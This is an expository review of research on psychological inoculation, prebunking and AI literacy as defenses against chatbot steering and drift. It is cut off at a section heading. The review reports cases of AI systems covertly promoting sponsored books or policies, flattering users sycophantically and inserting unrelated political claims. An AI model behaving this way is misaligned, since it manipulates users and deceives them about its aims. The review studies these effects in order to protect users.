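# Psychological inoculation and user literacy as defenses against AI steering and AI drift

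## Steering, drift and the case for training users

Psychological inoculation is a way of making people harder to mislead by showing them a weakened example of a misleading argument or technique, and explaining what is wrong with it, before they encounter the real thing. The psychologist William McGuire introduced the idea in 1961 and borrowed the name from vaccination. Researchers who use it against online misinformation usually call it prebunking. It is one of several defenses that prepare the audience rather than change the message. Forewarnings tell people that a message or conversation may be meant to influence them. Media literacy courses teach people to find, check and judge media content, and AI literacy courses teach how AI systems work and fail, and when to rely on them.

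Researchers built most of these defenses for propaganda, advertising and false news, where somebody wants the audience to end up believing or buying something. Chatbots complicate this. A company can certainly instruct one to push a product or a policy. But a chatbot can also change what its users think without anyone having planned it, simply because of how the developer trained it and how people use it. Whether the same training protects people in both situations is an open question, and much depends on what a trained user would have to notice. (The "inoculation prompting" of machine learning, the subject of *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), is a different thing: a method of training language models so that unwanted traits show up less in later use.)

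### Two kinds of influence

Steering is when an AI system influences users toward an end that someone built or instructed it to pursue. For example, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had frequent e-book readers pick a book from a real catalog in which a randomly chosen fifth of the titles secretly counted as sponsored. Among people who used an ordinary search page with sponsored titles near the top, 22.4% picked one, close to the 20% expected by chance. Among people who talked to a chatbot instructed to promote the sponsored titles, 61.2% did.

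Drift is a gradual change in users' beliefs or preferences whose direction nobody chooses. It is a by-product of how companies optimize AI systems and how people use them. The best-measured example is a trivial one, the spread of the word "delve", which early versions of ChatGPT used far more than people do. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, presumably did not intend to change how people speak. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, transcribed hundreds of thousands of unscripted podcast episodes and found the word spreading into speech. In science and technology shows, 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release, its use was about 44% higher than they estimate it would have been without ChatGPT.

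The same researchers then had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that always used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". When the players later described new pictures without the chatbot, they used its word 58% of the time and the other synonym 23% of the time. Only 15 of them had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary. The experimenters picked the words, so the game only simulates drift.

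### Intent, recognition and speed

Definitions in this field tend to combine separate questions. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering toward an objective hidden from the user. *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift* (Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues, 2026) describes drift as a "gradual, often unnoticed shift away from a baseline condition". Both are reasonable descriptions of what worries people, but they are awkward for judging user training because they partly settle in advance whether the user notices. It is better to ask separately whether anyone intended the influence, whether the user recognizes it, and whether it works in one conversation or over months.

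Recognition here means noticing, while it happens, that something is influencing one's views, and in which direction. In the book experiment, only 22.3% of the people who faced the openly persuasive chatbot reported any bias afterwards. Those who did were usually right about the direction, and about 80% of the books they named were sponsored. The difficulty was therefore in suspecting any bias at all. The 22.3% may also be too high, since asking people whether an AI system influenced them can itself prompt them to say yes, as Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) warn in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*.

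Suppose the owner of a writing assistant secretly biases its suggestions. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports experiments in which such suggestions shifted the writers' own attitudes. In Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, the information scientist Mor Naaman says that few people realize this is happening. The owner is steering the users, but to them it looks like help with a sentence.

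Sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with and validate its user even when the user is wrong, is a less clear case. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a leading ChatGPT model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), one likely contributor was a new training signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A few expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but users in the trial liked it, so the company released it. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. Users do not reliably notice everyday sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that people called a flattering chatbot objective about as often as an unflattering one.

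When a company knows that its users reward flattery and keeps training on their ratings, the result still counts as drift, though the line between drift and steering is thin. The company has chosen to pursue approval, but it hasn't chosen which beliefs to strengthen, because those depend on what each user already thought.

Slow influence can also be steering. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) ran a chatbot that argued against each user's position on universal basic income for eight weeks, whenever the topic fitted the conversation. Users found it only slightly more biased than an unmodified chatbot. As a much more noticeable case, they cite Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, which in May 2025 began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball.

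| Case | Did someone choose the direction? | Do users recognize it? | How long does it take? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot promoting sponsored books | Yes | About one in five | One conversation |
| Secretly biased writing assistant | Yes | Mostly not | One writing session |
| Chatbot covertly arguing one policy | Yes | Slightly | Weeks |
| Chatbot that flatters because users reward it | No | Sometimes | One conversation or many |
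| Spread of "delve" | No | Rarely, until the word became notorious | Months |

The second column refers to choices made by people. Carroll and colleagues describe a recommender system, the software that selects what a user sees next, that earns more reward in training when users watch for longer. Such a system could learn to draw people into a long video series and keep them watching because they have already put in so many hours. This would be drift, because no person chose that direction. The pressure on users might still be as systematic as an advertising campaign, so drift is not necessarily weak or random.

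### Beliefs, preferences and ordinary learning

AI systems can change both what users believe to be true and what they want. The difference matters for training because beliefs are easier to check than preferences. Someone who suspects that a chatbot misled them about the cost of a basic income can look up the figures. They can't check in this way whether they should want a basic income, or prefer a thriller to a biography. They can compare what they want now with what they wanted a year ago, but they have to judge the difference using tastes and values that the AI system may already have changed.

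Most change of either kind is harmless, and much of it is the reason people use chatbots. Someone who asks how compound interest works may come away with new beliefs and a new wish to save. This makes unwanted influence hard to measure. Carroll and colleagues point out that if the baseline is the person's state before using the system, a news recommender would count as harmful whenever it keeps someone informed. An alternative baseline is an estimate of how the person would have changed without the system.

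*Constructive Alignment* (2026) uses this kind of comparison to set a formal limit on influence. It measures the distance between the preferences a person would be expected to have at a given time under the AI system's behavior and those expected under some reference behavior. The proposal caps both the total distance accumulated over a period and the change at each step, so that a system could not move people's preferences very far or very fast. The limit depends on the choice of reference behavior, and the right choice depends on a person's culture and stage of development.

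The distance between a person's views and what they would otherwise have been cannot by itself separate learning from distortion, because a good teacher also changes students' views a great deal. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), which deals with moral preferences that shift over time, looks instead at how the change happened. It treats a change as "legitimate" if it reflects a real development in the person's moral reasoning. That criterion seems better, but it is little use to someone in the middle of a conversation. The obvious rough test is whether they could give someone else a reason for changing their mind, but it fails against flattery, which supplies plenty of reasons.

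### Four premises

Training users is attractive because it does not depend on the goodwill of developers who, as Cheng and colleagues note, have little incentive to curb flattery that keeps people coming back. Users can also take a skill from one product to the next. Lopez-Lopez and colleagues favor what psychologists call boosting, which means giving people simple strategies they can reuse, because they think it supports people's agency.

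Komissarov (2026), in *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*, applies inoculation directly to AI. In his account, learners start out impressed and trusting, then experience an AI failure that has consequences for them, such as an invented citation. From that experience they learn when to accept an answer, when to verify it and when to ask a human expert. He thinks merely telling students that AI systems make things up would leave them much less resistant. He accepts that the AI system "is not intentionally manipulating the user", so his proposal extends a defense against persuaders to a case that has no persuader. He also accepts that the approach was untested for AI when he wrote.

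For training to protect people against steering and drift alike, four things have to be true:

1. Training teaches people to recognize influence.
2. People can discount influence once they recognize it.
3. The skill lasts, and it transfers to cases that the training did not cover.
4. Drift offers users something to recognize.

The first three would be enough against steering, but none of them is safe to assume. Salvi and colleagues told one group of shoppers beforehand that the chatbot would promote certain books, and put a "Sponsored" label on each. In that group, 55.5% chose a sponsored title, down from 61.2%, a difference small enough to be chance. Knowing about the influence did little to counter it, at least when choosing something as cheap as an e-book.

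Decades of research into propaganda give the least guidance on the last premise, because propaganda contains a message that people can learn to spot and drift does not. Lopez-Lopez and colleagues think that users can learn to detect drift from its symptoms: they keep rephrasing the same question, the same framing returns, and they grow more certain. They propose that users who notice these symptoms stop and ask for alternatives. The proposal is sensible, but a user who is converging on the right answer might show the same symptoms.

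The word "delve" offers a small real-world test of whether people resist AI influence once they recognize it. After the word became notorious as a mark of AI writing, podcasters used it less, and in science and technology shows its use fell to about 15% below the expected level. Podcasters seem to have recognized the word and then resisted it, but newer GPT models also stopped favoring it, so it is unclear how much of the fall was due to embarrassment. Other words common in ChatGPT's writing, such as "meticulous" and "showcase", stayed above their expected levels. At best, people learned to avoid a particular word without learning to notice how they pick up words in general.

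Some kinds of training could still help even if drift has no signs that users can learn to recognize. Lopez-Lopez and colleagues also suggest fixed habits, such as making at least one independent check before acting on an AI system's advice when the stakes are high. A habit like this works even when nothing feels wrong. It would do less to protect users' preferences, because there is often nothing to check them against.

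### Reading the experiments

Most of the evidence on these premises comes from randomized experiments. Researchers assign participants to groups at random, treat the groups differently and compare the results. With enough people, random assignment makes the groups similar on average in age, politics, stubbornness and every other trait, so a large difference in the results almost certainly comes from the treatment.

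A control group goes without the treatment, and what its members do instead matters a great deal. If Salvi and colleagues had compared their persuasive chatbot only with a search page, the gap might have reflected the appeal of chatting. So they added a chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally. With that chatbot, 26.8% of people chose a sponsored book, so most of the effect came from the persuasion. Researchers can't always assign people by lottery. They can't keep half the world from using ChatGPT, for example. Yakura and colleagues instead combined words that ChatGPT does not favor into a mix whose popularity had tracked that of "delve" before ChatGPT's release. After the release, the two diverged. This is weaker evidence than a lottery gives, so the guessing game is a useful addition.

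Preregistration guards against hindsight, because even honest researchers who see their data first can talk themselves into whichever analysis gives the neatest result. *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* lists three elements: fixing the design and analysis in advance, posting the plan publicly before seeing the outcomes, and reporting every planned analysis. Salvi and colleagues had preregistered their prediction that warnings and labels would reduce persuasion, so they had to report that it failed.

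A percentage point is the difference between two percentages. A rise from 22.4% to 61.2% is 38.8 percentage points, although the share nearly tripled. The distinction matters when a warning "halves" an effect, because halving removes 10 points from a 20-point effect but only 1 point from a 2-point effect.

Many outcomes are ratings on a scale, and the scales differ from study to study. To compare them, researchers divide the difference between the two groups' averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread around the average. The result is a standardized effect size, often written *d*:

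*d* = (average of the treated group − average of the control group) ÷ standard deviation

By a common rule of thumb, a *d* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. In the study by Velez and colleagues, a single openly persuasive conversation had an effect of 0.36, or about half a point on a five-point scale. When they recoded one question as a yes-or-no vote, the effect was 21 percentage points. If answers follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.36 puts the average treated person above roughly 64% of the control group. Because these figures are averages, the same *d* can come from a slight shift in everybody or a large shift in a few people.

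## How inoculation works

McGuire started from the observation that people protect their beliefs mostly by avoiding counterarguments and rarely collect reasons for them. They can therefore be very sure of a belief that nobody around them questions, yet have no practice in defending it. He compared them to a person raised in a germ-free environment. Giving them more reasons for the belief would not help much, because those would seem to state the obvious, but a small dose of opposition might help.

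### McGuire's experiments

In *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, McGuire (1961) tested this on what he called cultural truisms, beliefs so widely shared that people hardly ever hear them attacked. He used four truisms about health, including that everyone should see a doctor at least once a year and that everyone should brush their teeth after every meal.

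The 168 participants, psychology students at the University of Illinois, thought they were taking a test of analytic ability. They read passages of about 600 words and underlined the main points. Some passages attacked a truism and others defended it. A supportive defense gave reasons for the belief, while a refutational defense brought up arguments against it and refuted them. Afterwards the students rated their agreement with each truism on a 15-point scale.

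Students rated truisms 12.44 on average when they had read nothing about them, and 9.94 when they had read only an attack. The table gives the average ratings when students read a defense before the attack.

| Defense read before the attack | Attack repeated the refuted arguments | Attack used new arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Supportive only | (nothing refuted) | 10.54 |
| Refutational only | 12.16 | 9.96 |
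| Both | 11.51 | 11.25 |

Before any attack, agreement was higher after the supportive defense (13.48) than after the refutational defense (11.30). But the supportive defense gave almost no protection once the attack came. McGuire concluded that a defense's immediate boost to a belief is a poor predictor of how well it will protect that belief later.

The refutational defense gave almost complete protection against the arguments it had refuted but none against new ones. In two earlier experiments, which left two days or a week between defense and attack, refutation had also helped against new arguments. McGuire suspected that students needed time to think of their own reasons because they had never needed any before. The supportive text may have supplied those reasons, which would explain why combining the two defenses worked against both kinds of argument.

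Defenses also worked about as well when students read them after the attack, so giving the defense first had no measurable benefit in this experiment. McGuire thought that running everything in one session might have hidden a difference.

*Sixty Years Later* (Fransen, Mollen and colleagues, 2023) repeated the first of McGuire's experiments with 679 students at Dutch universities, leaving two to seven days before the attack. Agreement fell by 1.40 points among inoculated students, 2.40 among those who had read a supportive defense and 2.22 among those who had read nothing. The inoculated students' drop was smaller partly because their agreement was slightly lower to begin with, presumably because they had just read objections. After the attack, their agreement was 0.6 points higher than the untreated group's. On one of the two topics, the value of antibiotics, inoculation did not work significantly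 better than no treatment.

The basic effect seems real, but fewer beliefs now count as the truisms McGuire designed inoculation to protect. When Fransen and colleagues tested his original truisms on students, none scored high enough to still count as one.

### Threat and refutational preemption

Inoculation theory has two working parts. Threat is the realization that one's belief is open to attack, and it is supposed to provide the motivation to defend it. Refutational preemption provides the material, namely arguments against the belief together with answers to them. In McGuire's example of the yearly visit to the doctor, they work like this:

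1. A student believes that everyone should see a doctor once a year and has never had to say why.
2. A text agrees that this is obviously true but mentions that critics exist. They say that yearly visits would swamp medical facilities and interfere with specialization. This is the threat. Many modern versions add an explicit warning that somebody may try to change the reader's mind.
3. The text answers both objections in detail. This is the refutational preemption. The dose is weak because each objection arrives with its rebuttal attached.
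4. Later the student reads a full-strength attack. If it claims that yearly visits would swamp medical facilities, the student has a reply. If it claims instead that checkups breed hypochondria, the student has only the unease from step 2 and whatever reasons that unease has prompted.

The theory's most ambitious claim is that inoculation also protects against arguments the treatment never mentioned, and the evidence for this is better than McGuire's single-session result suggests. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Inoculation Theory* (Banas and Rains, 2010) pooled 54 tests and found that inoculation reduced attitude change about equally whether the attack used arguments the treatment had refuted or new ones. Fransen and colleagues quote effect sizes from that analysis that correspond to a *d* of about 0.43 compared with no treatment and 0.22 compared with a supportive defense. A *d* of 0.43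 means that the average inoculated person resists persuasion better than about two-thirds of untreated people.

The same analysis gave less support to the theory's explanation of why this happens. Resistance did not increase significantly with greater threat or with greater personal involvement in the issue. McGuire had also expected resistance to build up and then decay as the delay before the attack grew, but the analysis did not find this pattern. So inoculation against arguments works on average, but perhaps not because it alarms people into building defenses. If it works simply because people have already heard the answers, someone has to know roughly which arguments the attack will use.

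### From claims to techniques

All of these treatments are claim-based, meaning they protect one belief against arguments about that belief, so each new topic needs a new text. Technique-based inoculation teaches people to spot a method of manipulation on any topic. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022), in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, give two reasons for the switch: establishing what is true can be hard, especially in politics, and different pieces of misinformation reuse the same few tricks.

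One such trick is the false dichotomy, which presents two options as if there were no others. In an article published by CREST, a British center for research on security threats, the psychologist Sander van der Linden describes a short video about false dichotomies that his team made with Google. The video opens with a warning that someone might try to manipulate the viewer's opinion. It then gives the weakened dose, a scene from *Star Wars* in which Anakin Skywalker tells his mentor, "If you're not with me, then you're my enemy." The video explains that disagreeing with Anakin does not make someone his enemy. The example is deliberately silly so that viewers' political views don't interfere with the lesson.

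Roozenbeek and colleagues first tested five such videos in six online experiments with 6,464 Americans. Each participant watched either an inoculation video or one about freezer burn, then rated ten invented social media posts, some manipulative and some neutral. The inoculated groups were better at telling which posts used the manipulation technique, with effect sizes from *d* = 0.28 to 0.68.

The team then ran two of the videos as advertisements on YouTube. Within a day of watching, a random 30% of viewers saw a one-question quiz in which they had to identify the technique, if any, in a headline. One headline, for example, presented better schools and action on street crime as the only two choices. The researchers compared 11,432 answers from viewers with 11,200 from similar users who had not seen the advertisements.

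Viewers named the technique correctly about 5% more often. The effect size implies at most one extra correct answer for every 20 viewers, and it fell just short of the minimum the team had set in advance as meaningful. But the videos cost about five cents per view, so even a small gain might be worth paying for if it reflects real protection.

There are reasons to doubt that it does. Users could skip the advertisement, and the treated group consisted of people who had watched at least 30 seconds of it, so they may have been more attentive to begin with. Every headline contained a manipulation technique, so the quiz could not test whether viewers had also begun to see manipulation in headlines that contained none, an issue also disputed in other inoculation studies. Someone who has just watched a video about false dichotomies may also pick "false dichotomy" from a list because the phrase is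 familiar.

### Playing and arguing

Texts and videos are passive formats, while active ones have people produce or refute the manipulation themselves. The best-known active format is the online game Bad News, by Roozenbeek and van der Linden. Players take the role of a misinformation creator and learn six common strategies by using them, according to *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, a review of inoculation studies. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on defending users against manipulative chatbots, reports that people who had played the game rated tweets that used such techniques as less reliable.

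The first inoculation experiment gives little support for the idea that practice works better than reading. It included both writing and reading versions, and the averages McGuire reported were the same for both, so Fransen and colleagues kept only the reading version.

A chatbot could make the work easier by adapting to each person. In *Conversational Inoculation to Enhance Resistance to Misinformation*, Szabó, Yang and colleagues (2026) built one on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It opens by siding with a misconception, such as one about brushing teeth, then pushes the user to find evidence against it. When one participant asked for sources, it declined and said that searching would strengthen the participant's ability to counter misinformation.

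The 61 participants each worked through four topics: exercise and mental health, binge drinking, dental care and protecting nature. The experiment was within-subject, meaning that every participant tried every method, each on a different topic. They argued with the chatbot on one topic, read a supportive essay on another, wrote their own refutations on a third and did nothing on the fourth. For each topic they then read a persuasive piece of misinformation. On McGuire's 15-point scale, their certainty in the true claim fell by this much:

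| Preparation | Average fall in certainty |
|---|---|
| Argued with the chatbot | 0.50 |
| Wrote refutations | 1.62 |
| Read a supportive essay | 1.80 |
| None | 2.18 |

The chatbot did significantly better than no preparation, but not significantly better than reading or writing. When Szabó and colleagues fitted a model that allowed for differences between people and topics, the chatbot's advantage over no preparation shrank to 0.32 points, which could easily be due to chance.

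Szabó and colleagues also report that the chatbot beat reading and writing after they adjusted for each person's susceptibility without preparation. That adjustment subtracts the same number from all of a person's results, so it should cancel out when comparing two methods in the same people, and it is unclear where the extra advantage comes from. They call their results "partial support" for the method, which seems fair for the comparison with no preparation but generous for the comparison with older methods.

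The experiment also had no control chatbot that talked about another topic, so any benefit might come from being engaged in a chat rather than from the refutation. The designers also noticed a tension in the role they had written, because a chatbot that is obviously trying to help does not feel like much of a threat.

### Naming a technique and resisting it

McGuire tested whether people still held their belief after an attack on it, as did Szabó and colleagues. Most modern prebunking studies instead measure whether people can identify a manipulation technique, or how reliable they find a post that uses one.

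Fransen and colleagues regard prebunking, which teaches people to recognize a bad message, as a different process from classic inoculation, which strengthens a person's belief about a topic. They point out that a person may know that information is misleading and still be influenced by it.

The video experiments of Roozenbeek and colleagues are consistent with this worry. In the first five, the effects ranged from 0.28 to 0.68 on recognizing the technique, from 0.10 to 0.32 on telling trustworthy from untrustworthy posts, and from 0.10 to 0.22 on willingness to share. The benefit was smaller for questions about what people would do than for questions about what the video had taught. The researchers did not ask participants whether they believed the posts' claims.

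*AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 7,286 people in which inoculation against emotional manipulation made people better at identifying it. They got no better at telling true from false unless they were also reminded to think about accuracy.

A defender of prebunking could reply that recognition is a necessary start and that some studies measure behavior. In *Psychological inoculation protects against the social media infodemic*, McPhedran, Ratajczak and colleagues (2023) showed 2,430 people in Britain a simulated social media feed containing real misinformation. Inoculated people engaged less with the misinformation, and inoculation worked better than labeling posts as false. These results are more convincing than quiz scores, although people can decline to share a post and still half believe it.

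Another weakness of the quiz format is that asking which technique a headline contains tells people there may be one to find. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, accept that inoculation improves recognition when researchers ask about it directly, but think it is unclear whether people then notice techniques without being asked. This matters a great deal for chatbots, because nobody prompts users to look for manipulation in an ordinary conversation. Most of the book shoppers in the experiment by Salvi and colleagues never suspected any bias. *AI Watchdog* adds that manipulative and helpful replies can alternate within one conversation, whereas nearly all the inoculation evidence comes from static posts, headlines and essays.

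The technique studies show that people can learn to recognize influence, at least when someone asks them to look for it. The evidence that people can resist an attack on a belief comes from the claim-based studies, and it covers only cases where someone knew beforehand which belief needed defending. None of the experiments above taught people to recognize a technique and then tested whether their own beliefs survived an attack that used it. Such an experiment would be the most useful one for AI steering, because a company that wants to change its users' minds will not announce the topic. Claim-based training would therefore often miss the belief under attack, and users would have to rely on technique-based training.

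### When no attitude is under attack

Classic inoculation requires a belief the person already holds and an attack that someone can foresee, but drift often involves neither. For example, podcasters who picked up "delve" had no prior attitude toward the word, and there was no argument for using it to refute in advance.

Flattery fits the inoculation model even worse, because it agrees with the user. A flattering chatbot gives people reasons for what they already think, much as McGuire's supportive defense did. In his experiment, such reasons raised confidence but left the belief almost as easy to overturn as before. The experiment covered only four health truisms, so it is weak evidence about chatbots, but users whose chatbots constantly agree with them could plausibly become surer of their views and less able to defend them.

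Inoculating these users in the classic way could make things worse, because it protects whatever a person already believes, true or false. Another of McGuire's truisms was that everyone should have a chest X-ray every year, which doctors no longer recommend. If a chatbot has already talked someone into an inflated view of their business plan, inoculation could help them fend off objections they need to consider.

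McGuire warned that it was risky to generalize his results to messages that people seek out or to influence from friends, because his students had to read an authoritative-sounding text full of facts. This caution applies to chatbots, which people seek out and some treat as friends.

The experiment in *Inoculating Resolve* (2022) tested whether inoculation could extend beyond beliefs about facts to protect people's New Year's resolutions. The messages produced the usual sense of threat but no resistance, whether measured by attitude, confidence or intention to keep the resolution. Because a resolution is closer to a preference than a health truism is, the result is a small reason to doubt that inoculation can protect people against drift in what they want. It also fits Banas and Rains's finding that threat explains little of inoculation's effect.

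Komissarov tries to get around the problem by using inoculation to build a new ability instead of protecting an existing attitude. He wants people to learn how far to rely on an AI system's answer, which he calls trust calibration. In his version, the threat is the frustration or embarrassment of having trusted an answer that turned out to be wrong. He suspects that this takes longer experience than a 90-second video can give.

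His evidence comes from a programming course with 57 students, taught partly by an AI voice assistant. One student let an AI system design a whole application, which then produced wrong results without any error message during a live demonstration. The student called the experience "humiliating" and afterwards designed the structure himself and tested the AI's code. Another student asked an AI system for feedback on a statistical analysis and got lavish praise, but a classmate then spotted a basic design error. The student who had received the praise began asking the AI system what was wrong with an approach before asking whether it was good.

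Komissarov acknowledges that this establishes little, because the course had no control group and no validated measure of trust, and he knew which pattern he hoped to see. He says a proper test would randomly assign students to experience failures, hear about them in a lesson, or get no training, and would later observe how they use AI and whether the skill carries over to other kinds of distortion.

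Komissarov also applies the older research loosely in places. He treats telling students that AI systems invent things as a supportive defense, so he expects it to be weak. But McGuire's supportive texts gave reasons for a belief, whereas a lesson on invented citations tells students that their trust may be misplaced, which is closer to threat. McGuire's results therefore don't show that such lessons fail. Komissarov also expects that hearing a voice assistant fail would unsettle students more than reading the same mistake, and so protect them better, but the weak link between threat and resistance gives little reason to expect better protection.

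The larger difficulty is that both students learned from failures that somebody noticed, one when an application broke in public and the other when a classmate caught a statistical error. If a user's tastes or opinions shift a little each month, nobody may ever notice, and Komissarov's cycle does not start until somebody does. The second student's habit of asking an AI system for objections looks more useful than the cycle that produced it, since anyone can do this before noticing that something is wrong.

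## How long the protection lasts

Researchers usually test inoculated people within minutes of training them, but people use chatbots for months or years. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five preregistered experiments, with 11,759 American participants in total, that followed people for up to a month.

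### A month of forgetting

In the first experiment, 1,825 people either did an unrelated word-sorting task or read a text that described the scientific consensus on climate change and prepared them for a misleading petition. The petition suggests that scientists disagree about whether humans are warming the planet. Participants saw it right away, about 8 days later or about 29 days later. They then estimated what percentage of climate scientists have concluded that humans are causing climate change (the correct answer is 97%). Among people who had not read the text, the petition lowered the average estimate from 84% to 80%. Among people who saw the petition right after reading the text, the average rose from 85% to 92%.

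In the second experiment, 674 people rated the reliability of social media posts that used manipulation techniques. Some of them had played Bad News, the game in which players create misinformation. The other three experiments used a video about emotionally manipulative language, and participants rated how manipulative they found various posts. The table gives effect sizes (*d*) relative to people who had no training. Boosters came eight or nine days after the original training.

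| Format | Immediately | After 8–9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with a booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Game | 0.78 | 0.24 (could be chance) | Not detectable | Not detectable |
| Video (fifth experiment) | 0.30 | Not tested | 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

The three formats had different outcome measures, so it is safer to compare each format's results over time, across the table, than to compare the formats with each other, down the table. The text format's effect fell by about half in the first eight days and by much less in the following three weeks. There was no sign of the early build-up that McGuire expected.

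The game experiment had about 135 people per group instead of the planned 220, so a small lasting effect may have gone undetected. In *Reports on Task WP2.2 (inoculation and diffusion)*, Maertens, Roozenbeek and van der Linden tested Bad Vaxx, a similar game about vaccine misinformation, in a larger experiment with 3,805 people. Each person took a single test on a random day within a month of the first session. Playing once helped for up to ten days, and playing again after about ten days extended the benefit to at least four weeks. Players also wrote messages to pass on what they had learned, but people who only read those messages did not improve significantly.

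According to the abstract of the 2025 paper, videos can remain effective for a month, but according to its discussion section, their effect lost significance within two weeks. These results probably differ because the experiments tested people differently. In the third experiment, each person took one test, either immediately or two weeks later. In the fifth, everybody rated posts right after the video and again at 29 days, and Maertens and colleagues think the early test itself worked as a booster.

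Capewell, Maertens and colleagues (2024) examined this in two experiments, one with a video and one with a game, reported in *Misinformation interventions decay rapidly without an immediate posttest*. They concluded that a test right after the lesson strengthens people's memory of it, and that training needs this kind of active practice to last. People who see a prebunking advertisement rarely take a test afterwards, so their protection probably lasts closer to two weeks than to a month.

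### Memory or motivation

Maertens and colleagues compared three explanations of why protection fades:

- In the motivation model, training alarms people into defending themselves, and protection wears off as the alarm does. This is close to McGuire's original theory.
- In the memory model, people are protected for as long as they remember what they learned.
- In the combined model, motivated people learn the lesson better, but memory then determines how long the protection lasts.

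They measured memory with a 12-question quiz about the training. They measured motivation by asking people how much they agreed, for example, that thinking about misinformation motivated them to resist it.

The researchers settled on the combined model, with memory as the main factor. In all three formats, people who remembered more also resisted better. In the game experiment, motivation had no detectable effect except through memory. The loss of protection also resembled an ordinary forgetting curve, steep at first and then flatter. Repeating the text or playing a new round of the game improved memory but not motivation.

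The fifth experiment tried to separate the two explanations by giving people different second videos, or boosters. One repeated the original, another warned about manipulation with emotional music but didn't explain the techniques, and a third explained the techniques again without the warning. The table shows the protection that remained at 29 days, and how much each booster raised memory and motivation compared with no booster (all as *d*).

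| Second video | Protection at 29 days | Gain in memory | Gain in motivation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated (no booster) | 0.23 | – | – |
| Original repeated | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.06 (could be chance) |
| Warning only | 0.26 | 0.10 (could be chance) | 0.02 (could be chance) |
| Explanation only | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.12 (could be chance) |

The explanation-only video did best, which supports the memory explanation. But the warning-only video is a poor test of motivation, because it did not make people more motivated. John Banas, co-author of the 2010 meta-analysis, reviewed the paper. In the published *Peer Review File*, he doubted that a warning alone could ever have worked, because it gave people nothing to think through. The team agreed and added the point to the paper.

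Repeating the original video improved recall at least as much as the explanation-only video, yet it added almost no protection. The game booster also improved recall but gave no detectable protection at 29 days. So the recall quiz did not quite measure whatever helps people resist. Within each experiment, the link between memory and resistance is also only a correlation, and attentive people would probably do better on both tests anyway.

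Memory still seems the better explanation. It fits Banas and Rains's finding that greater threat did not bring significantly more resistance, and the forgetting curve is hard to explain without it. But the evidence for boosters is weaker than the paper's conclusion that they "consistently helped to restore intervention effects". The difference between reading the text once and reading it twice was small enough to be due to chance. The most useful practical lesson is that a reminder should teach the content again, because just repeating the warning about manipulators does not seem to help.

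One reviewer objected to calling a month "long-term" and to the vaccine metaphor, since childhood vaccines protect for years. The team replied that memory researchers call anything beyond a few seconds long-term. The team kept the title but added a sentence acknowledging that psychological inoculation generally protects less than a vaccine and wears off faster.

### Five months on Instagram

Van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues (2026) found a much longer effect in *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*. With funding from Google's Jigsaw unit, they showed a 19-second video advertisement to 375,597 Instagram users in Britain aged 18 to 34. The video warned about emotional manipulation and used the invented headline "Yoga linked to terrifying full body cancer" as its weakened dose.

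Between one and ten days later, users saw a poll with a single headline and had to choose whether it was an example of fearmongering or of a false dilemma. The researchers collected 403 answers from people who had watched at least half of the video and 403 from people who had not seen it. Fearmongering, the correct answer, was chosen by 59.6% of viewers and 38.2% of non-viewers, a gap of 21 percentage points. Five months later the researchers polled both audiences again, probably reaching mostly different people. This time 66.4% of viewers and 44.0% of non-viewers answered correctly, a gap of 22 points.

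Taken at face value, the results show that the lesson's effect did not fade in five months, whereas the videos in the study by Maertens and colleagues lost their measurable effect within weeks unless people took a test. Van der Linden and colleagues suggest that a short lesson about one technique is easier to remember. That is possible, but the videos in the 2025 paper also taught one technique, and some lasted only 30 seconds.

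A simpler explanation is that the two groups differed from the start. Instagram does not let advertisers assign users at random, so the team assigned them by birth month and never showed the video to people born in April, July or October. That is a sensible substitute for random assignment, but only about 12% of the users who received the advertisement watched enough of it to enter the poll, while the comparison group included everyone, whether or not they would have watched such a video. As with the YouTube advertisements, those who kept watching may have been more attentive to begin with, and that advantage would not fade as the video's effect wore off.

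The team could have avoided this by polling everyone who was due to get the video, including those who scrolled past it. But if only the 12% who watched it had benefited, a true gain of 21 points among them would have shrunk to about 2.5 points across the whole group, which is too small to distinguish from chance with about 800 answers.

The poll was also very weak evidence, because Instagram allows only one question with two possible answers. Both answers named a manipulation technique, so nobody could reply that the headline wasn't manipulative. The untrained group did worse than the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that something specific to this headline made the wrong answer attractive. Fewer than 1% of the users in each group replied. Van der Linden and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems.

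The study is weak evidence that a 19-second video protects anyone for five months. It does show that prebunking is cheap to distribute, at $8.25 per thousand showings, and that interested viewers do better than other users on one recognition question.

### Election rumors and AI-written prebunking

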